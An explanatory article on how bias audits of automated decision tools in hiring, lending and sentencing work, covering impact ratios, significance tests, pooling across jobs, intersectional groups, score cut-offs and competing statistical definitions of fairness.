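# Bias audits of automated decisions in hiring, lending and criminal sentencing

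## What is a bias audit, and what does it examine?

A bias audit tests whether a tool that scores, ranks or recommends people treats them differently by characteristics such as race, sex or age, and whether anything justifies the difference. These tools, called automated decision systems, are software whose output decides, or helps decide, whether a person gets an interview, a loan or a shorter sentence. A vendor usually builds and sells the tool, and a deployer (an employer, a lender or a court) uses it. Either may commission an audit. Academics, regulators and campaign groups also run their own, and a few laws, such as New York City's Local Law 144, require audits.

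### Protected groups, treatment, impact and proxies

Auditors take much of their vocabulary from American employment law. A protected group is one that discrimination law names. US federal law forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age (40 and over), disability or genetic information (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*). Being 55 therefore puts an applicant in a protected group, unlike having a long commute.

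Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of their group. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face disadvantages one group more than another. Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), describe a 2019 case of each, brought by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against employment discrimination. The EEOC accused a retail chain, Sactacular Holdings, of disparate treatment after employees at two shops told a male applicant that the company did not consider men for sales jobs. It sued the trucking firm Schuster over a physical abilities test required of all applicants, alleging that the test had a disparate impact on women.

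A proxy is an input that carries information about group membership without naming the group, such as the line "English, Tamil, Hindi" on a Singaporean CV. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 CVs without names, added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of four ethnic groups and two sexes, and asked language models to guess each applicant's ethnicity and sex. For ethnicity, the models scored between 0.925 and 0.997 on F1, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect. For one model, Gemini 3 Flash, removing the hobbies, volunteering and activities made little difference, but removing the languages as well lowered the score to 0.130. Deleting names therefore does not hide ethnicity from the software. Employers also cannot simply delete everything else that correlates with a group because, as Wilson and Caliskan point out, much of it is tied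 to achievements relevant to the job.

### What the tools do in each domain

Employers use automated tools to sift job applications. In March 2026, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published a report on the practice, *Recruitment rewired*. Its introduction lists tools that score CVs, predict whether a candidate will get through the selection process, and assess people through games or psychometric tests. A recruiter or hiring manager nominally makes the decision.

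Estimates of how many employers use AI in hiring vary widely. SHRM, an American association for human-resources staff, surveyed 1,908 HR workers in December 2025 and found that 39% had AI in their HR function and 27% used it in recruiting. Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* describes a 2026 poll of 1,000 hiring managers by Resume Genius, a résumé-software company, in which 79% reported AI somewhere in hiring. Much of that use was scheduling, sourcing and drafting. The most relevant figure for an audit is the 35% who used AI to screen or rank applicants, which is fairly close to SHRM's figures. These figures don't separate language models from older software, but some products do use language models. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* (2026) reports that one vendor, Talenteria, advertises ChatGPT for initial candidate screening.

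In lending, the tool estimates how likely an applicant is to default. The lender sets the cut-off and makes the decision, and for routine consumer credit no one needs to look at the file. The established tools are statistical credit scores, but researchers have also tested language models on loan applications. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests across lending, hiring and medical triage. Such tests show how a model responds to a loan file, but it is unclear how often lenders let a language model make the decision.

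In sentencing, the tool estimates the risk that a defendant will be rearrested. The judge sees this score alongside other material and decides the sentence. Familiar tools such as COMPAS calculate statistical scores from items such as age and criminal record, and they predate large language models. Most of the evidence on language models therefore comes from hiring, and a job application is the easiest case to follow.

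### One application, step by step

A large company that screens job applicants with a language model may first ask them what the ICO's *Key findings* chapter calls "kill questions". These are yes-or-no questions that filter out people the employer could not hire, for example because they have no right to work in the country. A badly chosen question can have a disparate impact even before the model is involved.

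A bias audit also examines applicants' documents, which can contain proxies for protected characteristics and can be scored on their style as well as their content. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) tested nine models on applications written by various models. The evaluators consistently gave higher scores to some models' writing than to others', and tended to favour their own. Privacy International found something similar in two commercial products. A CV that ChatGPT had assembled from the wording of the job advertisement outscored a human-written one, even though the ChatGPT version didn't name the candidate's employers or universities. Neither result directly concerns a protected group, but this kind of preference would put older applicants at a disadvantage, for example, if they used the favoured writing tools less.

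The vendor or deployer then puts the documents into a prompt, which sets out the criteria and the form of the answer. An instruction to prefer unbroken work histories would count against people who took time out to raise children, most of them women. Less obvious instructions matter too. Tan and colleagues found that asking a model to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict did not reliably make the verdicts fairer, and widened the gaps between groups for some models.

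Models learn associations in training, and these vary from one model to the next. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, showed the same pairs of applications to fourteen models. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, gave a positive answer to applications with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than to those with Black-sounding names. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black-sounding names by 3.01 points, and several models showed no measurable gap. A vendor may therefore change a product's bias just by swapping its model. Some tools convert the CV and the job description into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and rank candidates by how close the two are, instead of asking the model for a verdict. Wilson and Caliskan tested models of this type, as did *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), a paper from the staffing company ManpowerGroup.

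The system's output is a score, a yes or no, or a place in a ranking, and it may vary even when the input is the same. Privacy International submitted identical CVs to identical job listings, ten at a time, and each product gave them differing scores. On Talenteria, the differences were large enough to separate an interview from a rejection. Such random variation need not favour any group, but an auditor who submits each application only once can easily mistake it for bias.

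A threshold then turns the score into a decision. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) warns that an employer may reject an application that scores below the threshold before a recruiter has looked at it. Whether a small bias changes the outcome depends on how close the applicant's score is to the threshold. If the threshold is 70, a two-point penalty would make no difference to a woman who would otherwise have scored 90, but would mean rejection for one who would have scored 71.

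The next stage is human review, in which a person examines the recommendation and has the authority to change it. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* chapter describes a manager who works from colour-coded results. The manager reviews the successful candidates properly, may do the same for some "amber" ones, and clicks through the rejection of the "red" ones. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated. The manager looks most closely at the candidates the tool already favoured, and a wrongly low score is not corrected.

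The final decision is the employer's, but employers do not always know how much of it they have delegated to automated tools. In 2025 the ICO contacted 37 employers that it thought were likely to use automated recruitment tools. Most thought the rules on automated decisions probably did not apply to them, but the ICO concluded that 16 were probably making such decisions.

### The bare model and the deployed tool

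An auditor can test the language model by itself or the whole product as an employer runs it. Gao and colleagues tested models by themselves, with no threshold or reviewer. They used one fixed prompt, required a one-word answer and set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero so that the model would answer the same way each time. This approach gave them control over the test and let them score 24,024 pairs per model. Others can repeat it without any vendor's permission.

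But no employer buys a bare model with that prompt. The product on sale adds its own instructions, filters and cut-offs, and sometimes its own randomness. A temperature of zero removes the shifting scores that Privacy International found. Deployers also use the same product in different ways. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied the vendor pymetrics, some of whose clients saw a plain "recommend" or "do not recommend", while others saw a red-yellow-green display or five tiers. A lenient threshold may mask a bias in the model, and a product with an even-handed model can still discriminate through a kill question. GPT-5.4-mini showed no measurable gap by race or sex in the test by Gao and colleagues, but an employer learns little from that about a particular product that runs on it.

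Deployed products are hard to test because the software is usually proprietary, which limits auditors' access. Privacy International could submit CVs and read the scores, but found little explanation of how the products calculated them. Bommasani and colleagues got much further because pymetrics gave them its records, under an agreement that gave the company no power to edit or veto the research.

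### Outcome audits

That study is an outcome audit, which compares the results that real applicants received across groups. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games, and a model (not a language model) trained on how the employer's existing staff played gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1. Anyone who scored above 0.5 was recommended.

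Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The rate for Black applicants was 90% of the rate for white applicants, well above the 80% threshold below which the American "four-fifths" rule of thumb calls for scrutiny. But when Bommasani and colleagues analyzed each position separately, they found an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.62% of positions, which had received 25.87% of Black applicants' applications. About 60% of applicants had not stated their race, so these figures cover only those who did, and the researchers expect the figures to understate the problem.

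A name-swapping experiment would have missed all this, since the tool scored game play and there was no name for an experimenter to change.

An outcome audit cannot show why a gap exists. Bertrand and Mullainathan explained in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004) that employers see more of a candidate than researchers do, so two people who look alike in the data may not have looked alike to the employer. An outcome audit can also miss bias. If a tool deducts a few points from Black applicants' scores, but the Black applicants for that job happen to be better qualified, they may be selected at the same rate as other applicants, and the audit will find no gap.

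### Matched-application tests

Auditors can instead use fictitious applicants. In a matched-application test, also called a correspondence audit, the auditor submits applications that are identical except for a signal of group membership, usually a name. The auditor assigns the names at random, so any systematic difference in the responses must come from the name.

Researchers in Britain were running tests of this kind by 1970. In the United States, others had sent trained pairs of actors to job interviews, but the actors in a pair were never identical, and they knew what the study was for. Bertrand and Mullainathan instead sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, under names such as Emily Walsh and Jamal Jones. Applicants with white-sounding names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and those with Black-sounding names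 about 15. A white-sounding name brought as many extra callbacks as eight more years of experience.

Kline and colleagues repeated the experiment on a scale that let them examine individual companies. They sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US employers, sampling up to 125 entry-level jobs at each, all in different counties. Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with distinctively white names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names. The gap varied considerably between companies, and the worst fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 firms as discriminating and expected no more than 5% of those identifications to be wrong. Gao and colleagues later copied this design, with a language model in place of the employer.

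If these had been real applicants, the employers as a group might well have passed an outcome audit, because the lower contact rate is 92% of the higher one, well above the four-fifths (80%) threshold. We can tell that employers were treating people differently by race only because the names were assigned at random.

Kline and colleagues note that the method can miss bias at later stages of hiring, or against applicants whose qualifications fall outside the range the study used. It is also poorly suited to finding disparate impact. In Schuster's physical test, for example, an auditor who builds a matched pair of one man and one woman gives both the same strength, because everything except sex has to be equal. The two get the same result, so the test looks fair even if many more women than men fail it in practice.

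## How is disparate impact measured?

Matched pairs rarely show that a neutral rule disadvantages one group more than another, so auditors measure disparate impact using real applicants' results. The usual method comes from guidelines that the EEOC and other US agencies adopted in 1978, which use the term "adverse impact". The arithmetic is simple, but it is harder to decide which applicants to count together and how much of a gap could be due to chance.

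### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the number of its applicants who received the favourable outcome, divided by the number who applied. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{s_g}{s_{top}}$$

Here *s_g* is the selection rate of group *g* and *s_top* is the highest rate of any group. The EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, which explains the guidelines, gives the example of an employer that hires 48 of 80 white applicants (60%) and 12 of 40 Black applicants (30%), so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.5. Under the four-fifths rule, the agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

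The agencies described the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb for focusing on serious gaps, and warned that an employer who passes may still be discriminating. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) criticises researchers in algorithmic fairness for equating the rule with disparate impact. The rule's legal standing is uncertain because the EEOC has moved to rescind the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

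The ratio can also hide a disparity when a tool lets nearly everyone through. In another of the EEOC's examples, a ban on applicants with arrest records disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, so the impact ratio is 0.94, which passes easily. But Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be rejected, and the agencies would count this as adverse impact. Auditors should therefore compare rejection rates as well when a tool rejects few applicants.

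### Size and significance

The impact ratio measures how large a gap is. A significance test measures how easily chance could have produced it, and the usual one for selection rates is the two-sample z-test:

$$z = \frac{s_{top} - s_g}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_{top}} + \frac{1}{n_g}\right)}}$$

The *n* terms are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and *p̂* is the selection rate of both groups combined. The denominator is the typical size of a gap that arises by chance. By convention, a result of 1.96 or more is statistically significant. If the tool were equally likely to select applicants from either group, a gap at least that large in either direction would appear about 5% of the time.

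Suppose a tool recommends 10 of 20 women and 14 of 20 men. The impact ratio is 0.71, which fails the four-fifths rule, but z is only about 1.3. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large roughly one time in five. Now suppose another tool recommends 50% of 4,000 women and 55% of 4,000 men. The ratio is 0.91, which passes, but z is about 4.5, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large less than one time in 100,000.

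The four-fifths rule often gives false alarms when groups are small. If a tool selects half of all applicants in the long run, whatever their group, two groups of 20 will still show a ratio below 0.8 nearly half the time. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of language-model agents, a hiring agent selected 50.0% of applications with names typical of white men and 64.6% of those with names typical of Black women, a ratio of 0.774. The gap was statistically significant in a separate test, but the paper treats the ratio only as a screening statistic because it rests on 24 invented applicant profiles.

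The significance test is less useful than the ratio for large groups. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) relied on the ratio because even minor gaps become statistically significant with thousands of applicants.

Under the guidelines (EEOC, 2024), a gap too small to break the four-fifths rule may still be adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger gap may not be if the numbers are small. The EEOC describes a check for small numbers that needs no statistics. For example, if an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants (20%) and 3 of 20 Black applicants (15%), the ratio is 0.75. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant in place of a white one, Black applicants would have had the higher rate. The agencies would not act on a result this fragile unless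 the pattern continued. But they also chose not to rely mainly on significance tests, because these often miss large, real differences in small samples.

A confidence interval for the ratio, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, is often more useful than either figure alone. For the tool that recommended 10 of 20 women, the 95% interval runs from about 0.42 to 1.21, so the tool might be severely biased against women or somewhat biased against men. For the tool with 8,000 applicants, it runs from about 0.87 to 0.95, which points to a real but modest gap.

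### The pooling problem

These calculations also depend on which applicants the auditor counts together. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants apply for each kind of job, with these results:

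| Jobs | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Lower rate divided by higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70% | 60% | 0.86 |
| Finance | 30% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Both together | 50% | 55% | 0.91 |

The pooled ratio passes comfortably, even though the ratio for finance jobs fails by a wide margin. Black applicants' advantage in warehouse jobs doesn't help those who want to work in finance.

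Pooling applicants across jobs can also create a gap in selection rates that doesn't exist within any single job. Suppose a tool selects 60% of warehouse applicants and 20% of finance applicants, regardless of race. If 800 of 1,000 white applicants apply to the warehouse and the rest to finance, while 800 of 1,000 Black applicants apply to finance and the rest to the warehouse, the pooled rates are 52% for white applicants and 28% for Black applicants. The ratio is 0.54, although the tool selects both groups at the same rate within each job.

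The 1978 guidelines largely avoid the problem of merged records, because the EEOC determines adverse impact for each job. But they were written with single employers in mind, and a vendor's records can cover hundreds of employers. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the official example for New York's Local Law 144 appears to merge records from different employers.

### The pymetrics study

The pymetrics records show how much disparity pooling can hide. The vendor's own researchers had published pooled results showing no gap that would prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they pooled all the applications for their study, published in May 2026. The rates for Hispanic (56.8%) and Asian (53.3%) applicants fell between those for white and Black applicants, so no group had an impact ratio below 0.90.

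The vendor's arithmetic was therefore sound, and the vendor had done more than many others to prevent bias. It aimed to remove disparities from every model it built. Outside researchers, whom it funded, inspected seven models and found that it had done so in training. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the 2026 study, told the trade publication HR Dive that the results surprised her: "I thought that their algorithms would be an example of best practice."

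A pooled figure is useful for checking whether the vendor's products, taken together, recommend fewer people from one group. Bommasani and colleagues instead examined each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact only if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96. They also required at least 30 applicants who had stated their race, which left 772 of the 1,746 positions for the analysis of Black applicants.

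Of those 772 positions, 136 met both conditions. Hundreds of significance tests will produce some positive results by chance, so the researchers applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, a stricter standard under which no more than about 5% of the flagged positions should be false alarms. This left 82 positions, or 10.6% of those tested.

| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications that went to the positions flagged after correction |
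|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Most of the findings for Hispanic applicants disappear after the correction, while most of those for Black and Asian applicants remain. The uncorrected figures may still matter to a regulator, which can pick out one employer and investigate further. Even the uncorrected figures leave out some gaps that could count as adverse impact under the guidelines. For example, they would exclude a position for which 50% of Black applicants and 55% of white applicants were recommended, however many thousands had applied.

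Press coverage has confused two of the results. About 26% of the *applications* from Black applicants went to positions with adverse impact against them, while about 31% of Black *applicants* applied to at least one such position. Stanford HAI's summary gives the 26% as a share of applicants, as does the headline of Lichtenberg's (2026) article, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, though its text is correct. Neither figure is the share of people the tool wrongly rejected. The shortfall is a better guide to the scale of the harm. It is the number of extra recommendations a group would have received if the tool had recommended it at the same rate as the most selected group in those positions. Bommasani and colleagues put the shortfall at 11,513 applications for Black applicants, or about 7% of all applications from that group, and 29,320 for Asian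 applicants, or about 4%.

Even when positions were grouped by occupation, the overall ratios could miss adverse impact in individual positions. In computing and mathematical jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, but one position in six had adverse impact against them. Only architecture and engineering had an overall ratio below 0.8, for both Black and Asian applicants, and that category contained at most ten tested positions for either group.

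The study's records end in December 2022, before language models became common in hiring, and a tool that scores games may behave differently from one that reads CVs. The researchers also had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so they could not tell whether a fairer model would have served the employer equally well. In HR Dive, Bana advised employers to find out by letting a random subset of applicants through the first stage and seeing how they fare. Lichtenberg reports that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

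### Rejection by every employer

An impact ratio compares groups within a single job. It does not measure whether the same people are rejected everywhere they apply, which Bommasani and colleagues call systemic rejection. This is more of a concern when many employers buy from one vendor. Bommasani and colleagues count a "do not recommend" as a rejection because employers with thousands of applicants are unlikely to consider those people further.

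Across the whole dataset, pymetrics turned down 41.8% of applications. If four decisions at that rate were independent, about 3% of applicants would fail all four, but 10% of those who applied to four positions received no recommendation. Only 522 people applied to ten positions, and 4% of them, or about 20 people, received no recommendation. The researchers also calculated a more careful baseline from the rejection rates at the actual positions. Systemic rejection, meaning rejection from every position a person applied to, exceeded that baseline at every number of applications.

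One reason is that pymetrics stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for 330 days. Forty-two models also served more than one employer, so an applicant could receive the same score twice from what looked like separate evaluations. But few applicants encountered the same model at two employers. More often, different models probably gave similar weight to the same results.

It is less clear how much of this the shared vendor causes, because independent employers would also tend to reject the same weak applicants. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an experiment by Kline and colleagues, in which rejections at different employers looked statistically independent. But Kline and colleagues invented their applicants and made them about equally appealing, so there were few weak candidates for every employer to reject. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their lack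 of information about applicant quality affects this finding, but not their finding on adverse impact.

They also asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, and obtained results for 939 people. The least successful applicant received 52 recommendations. Because nobody applies to 495 jobs, the researchers then limited the simulation to models that applicants with overlapping choices had encountered. In that simulation, a person needed to apply to 25 positions to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

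### Intersectional groups and small cells

Auditors can also miss a disparity by looking at race and sex separately. Suppose a tool selects 40% of Black women, 60% of Black men, 60% of white women and 40% of white men, with equal numbers of applicants in each group. The selection rate is 50% for Black applicants, white applicants, women and men, so the impact ratios for race and sex are both 1. But Black women have an impact ratio of 0.67 when compared with Black men or white women.

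The EEOC did not require employers to compare subgroups defined by both race and sex, because it considered a procedure without adverse impact by race or sex unlikely to have one on a subgroup. The pymetrics data partly support that view, since Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact against Black women in 8.5% of tested positions and against Black men in 9.7%. However, the positions with adverse impact against Black women drew 44% of the applications from Black women who had stated both their race and sex.

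Comparing more groups also lowers the ratios for purely arithmetical reasons. Each group's rate is divided by the highest group's rate, which tends to rise, partly by chance, as groups are added. When the researchers divided applicants by sex as well as race, the average ratio for Black applicants fell from 0.84 to about 0.80 for both sexes. But the ratio for white applicants also fell, from 0.96 to 0.91 for women and 0.92 for men. An auditor should allow for this effect before interpreting a lower intersectional ratio as extra bias.

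Small subgroups also make it hard to tell who fares worst. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) ran audits on US census survey data and left out groups with fewer than 25 people. Even so, when Tomar repeated an audit with the same method and a new random sample, the race-and-sex group with the least accurate predictions changed 58% of the time. Tomar recommends publishing how much an audit's results shift between such runs alongside the results themselves.

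Setting a minimum group size as a percentage is a poor solution. The EEOC generally asked employers to assess only groups that make up at least 2% of the local labour force or the applicants. New York's law lets auditors exclude groups below 2% of the data, and *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) warns that this may leave out those most vulnerable to bias. Two percent of 500 applicants is ten people, too few for a reliable ratio, while 2% of the pymetrics data is more than 67,000 people, which is plenty. A minimum number of people, such as the 30 that Bommasani and colleagues used, makes more statistical sense, and auditors can reach it by combining several years of records for the same job.

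### Applicants with no recorded race

To audit outcomes, an auditor needs to know which group each applicant belongs to, and employers often lack this information. In the pymetrics data, 60% of applicants had no recorded race and 52% had no recorded gender. Some had declined to answer, but Bommasani and colleagues explain that employers also decided whether pymetrics could ask, so the missing data may be concentrated at particular employers. Auditors sometimes estimate race from names and addresses, a method more familiar in lending, but the pymetrics records contained no names.

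The researchers expect their results to be underestimates, because they could not count every affected applicant and had to leave out positions where too few applicants stated their race. This is reasonable for the total number of people and positions affected, but the share of positions with adverse impact could be too high or too low, because people who state their race may differ from those who don't. For example, a tool might select half of all Black applicants and half of all white applicants. If 70% of the successful Black applicants stated their race but only 30% of the unsuccessful ones did, the recorded selection rate for Black applicants would be 70%. If all white applicants stated their race, their recorded rate would be 50%, and the audit would show an impact ratio of 0.71 for white applicants, although the tool selected both groups at the same rate.

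Tomar also tested how incomplete data affect auditors' choice between methods for making a model fairer. Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels changed the choice in 37% of comparisons, but repeating the whole audit with complete labels and a new random sample changed it in 54%. Missing data were therefore not the main reason the choice changed. However, Tomar used the complete labels to measure the gaps between groups, so the result does not show how reliable an audit would be without them.

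The 1978 guidelines require employers to keep records of how their selection procedures affect people by race and sex. If an employer has no such data and employs unusually few people from a group, the guidelines let agencies infer adverse impact. Constangy's *The Big Ten* lists repeal of these record-keeping requirements among the EEOC's plans. Without them, employers would have less reason to collect the data that bias audits depend on.

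### The cut-off for a score

Many tools produce a score, and an auditor can only calculate a selection rate after choosing a cut-off. That choice can determine the result. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, demonstrate this with two groups whose scores have the same average but a different spread. Suppose both groups average 50 and follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 5 in group A and 15 in group B:

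| Cut-off | Group A selected | Group B selected | Lower rate divided by higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 98% | 75% | 0.76 |
| 50 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 60 | 2% | 25% | 0.09 |

The tool disadvantages group B at a cut-off of 40 and heavily disadvantages group A at 60, but it appears perfectly fair at 50. An auditor who compares average scores would also find no difference.

The version of New York's rules that Filippi and colleagues examined uses the median score of all applicants as the cut-off. The researchers, who worked at the audit firm Holistic AI, compared this with the cut-off used by a recruitment company, which accepted candidates who scored above 50 on a scale of 0 to 100. Using data on 77,460 candidates, they tested both cut-offs on each of the company's ten models by sex and by ethnicity, which made 20 comparisons. In four of these, the two cut-offs gave different results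 under the four-fifths rule. In three of those four, the median passed and the company's cut-off failed.

Filippi and colleagues propose two alternatives that cover the whole range of scores. One is the average impact ratio across all possible cut-offs, and the other is the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. These are useful to a vendor that does not know how its clients will use the scores. But they give weight to cut-offs that no employer would choose, such as one that accepts 95% of applicants. When the deployer has a fixed cut-off, the auditor should test it and a few on either side, in case the deployer changes it.

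Bommasani and colleagues calculated the pymetrics results using the vendor's standard cut-off, but some clients saw the recommended applicants in tiers. A client that interviewed only the top tier would have lower selection rates than those in the study, and its impact ratios could be better or worse.

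## Which definition of fairness should a tool be held to?

An impact ratio compares how often a tool favours each group, whether or not its predictions were right. A lender whose tool rejects more applicants from one group may reply that more people in that group default. To test that reply, an auditor has to compare the tool's predictions with what happened afterwards. Auditors can make this comparison in several ways, and the same tool can pass one test and fail another.

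### True and false positives

Take a tool that predicts which loan applicants will default, and a lender that rejects everyone the tool flags. Every applicant falls into one of four cells:

| | Not flagged (approved) | Flagged (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | True negative | False positive |
| Would default | False negative | True positive |

A "positive" here is a flag, which counts against the applicant. A false positive is an applicant who would have repaid but is refused a loan, and a false negative is one who gets a loan and defaults.

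Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, and the auditor somehow knows what all of them would have done with a loan. The base rate of default is 50% in group A and 30% in group B, and the tool produces these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default, flagged (true positives) | 300 | 180 |
| Would default, approved (false negatives) | 200 | 120 |
| Would repay, flagged (false positives) | 200 | 120 |
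| Would repay, approved (true negatives) | 300 | 580 |

### Definitions that compare groups

Equal selection rates, also called demographic or statistical parity, require the lender to approve the same share of each group. This tool fails because the lender approves 50% of group A and 70% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.71. The definition protects a group from exclusion whatever the cause, and an auditor can check it without knowing who would have repaid. But Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, point out that a decision-maker could meet it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. This can easily happen when there is little data on one group. People who receive loans they can't repay may end up worse off. The definition also rules out even a perfect predictor if default is more common in one group. Chouldechova (2017),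 in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers equal selection rates well suited to employment and admissions, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

Equal error rates, or equalized odds, require the same false negative rate and the same false positive rate in each group. The false negative rate is the share of defaulters the tool misses, which is 40% in both groups. The false positive rate is the share of good borrowers it flags, which is 40% in group A (200 of 500) and 17% in group B (120 of 700). This definition protects good borrowers in a group with many defaulters. But a lender may need a different cut-off for each group to meet it, and would then reject some people in one group who are safer than people it accepts in the other.

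Equal opportunity, a looser version that Hardt and colleagues also proposed, requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups. Here the lender approves 60% of them in group A and 83% in group B, so its tool fails the test. The definition doesn't cover defaulters, so a tool can satisfy it while catching far more of them in one group than in the other. Auditors also need to check how a study uses the term. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026), a study of credit default, applies equal opportunity to people who actually defaulted, comparing the share of them that the model catches in each group. The lender's tool would pass that version because it catches 60% of defaulters in each group, even though it approves good borrowers at very different rates.

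Equal predictive value, or predictive parity, requires a flag to be right equally often in each group. The tool passes, because 60% of the people it flags in each group would default. The definition protects people from a flag that exaggerates the risk for their group. But it allows the lender to reject good borrowers in group A more than twice as often as those in group B, and it doesn't test approvals. Of the people the lender approves, 40% would default in group A and 17% in group B.

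Predictive value also varies with the population. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) examines a tool that predicts violent reoffending. In a county with a base rate of 17.3%, 47% of the tool's flags were right. At a base rate of 2%, only 8% would be.

Calibration applies to the score, before anyone sets a cut-off. A score is calibrated if the people who receive it default equally often in every group. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan also require the score to match the observed rate, so that 20% of the people with a score of 0.2 default. They note that without calibration, a decision-maker has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group.

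Calibration is a weak protection, however, because a crude model can satisfy it. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a hypothetical bank that scores applicants by zip code alone. If Black and white applicants from the same area default equally often, the scores are calibrated. The bank can still use them to refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in areas with many defaults.

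### Fairness to an individual

All these definitions compare group totals, in which opposite errors can cancel out. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) gave a language model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications, each with one typically Black name and one typically white name. The model approved 27.13% of the applications with Black names and 27.27% of those with white names, a difference that chance easily explains. But in 22 pairs it approved only one of the two applications, 12 times the one with the white name and 10 times the one with the Black name.

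*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines fairness for a single person. A decision is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. The comparison changes everything that group membership has caused, not just the name on an application. If an applicant was denied a job because of discrimination, the comparison is with a life in which they got it.

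Their simplest example is an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. If people of one race also tend to like red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, they pay more for no good reason. In this example, including race in the model helps where leaving it out does not, because the model can then separate a taste for red from aggressive driving.

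Counterfactual fairness protects people whose records reflect past discrimination, but it is hard to know how their lives would have gone if they had belonged to another group. As *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) explains, someone first has to choose which counterfactual worlds to consider. Two auditors with different assumptions about cause and effect could reach opposite verdicts on the same tool.

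Counterfactual fairness can also be extremely demanding. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) simulated college admissions and found that the only counterfactually fair policies in the simulation were lotteries that gave every applicant the same chance, whatever their test scores.

### Why the definitions conflict

The lending tool passed the tests for predictive value and false negatives but failed the one for false positives. No tool could have passed all three with these base rates, as Chouldechova showed with an identity that follows from the four cells of the table. Let *p* be the base rate, PPV the share of flagged people who would default, and FNR the share of defaulters the tool misses.

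In a group of *N* people, *pN* would default and the tool catches a share 1 − FNR of them, which gives *pN*(1 − FNR) true positives. For every PPV correct flags there are 1 − PPV wrong ones, so the number of false positives is the number of true positives multiplied by (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who would repay gives the false positive rate:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

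If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, only the first term, *p*/(1 − *p*), can differ. With a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4, the other two terms multiply to 0.4. The first term is 1 in group A and about 0.43 in group B, so the false positive rate must be 40% in group A and about 17% in group B.

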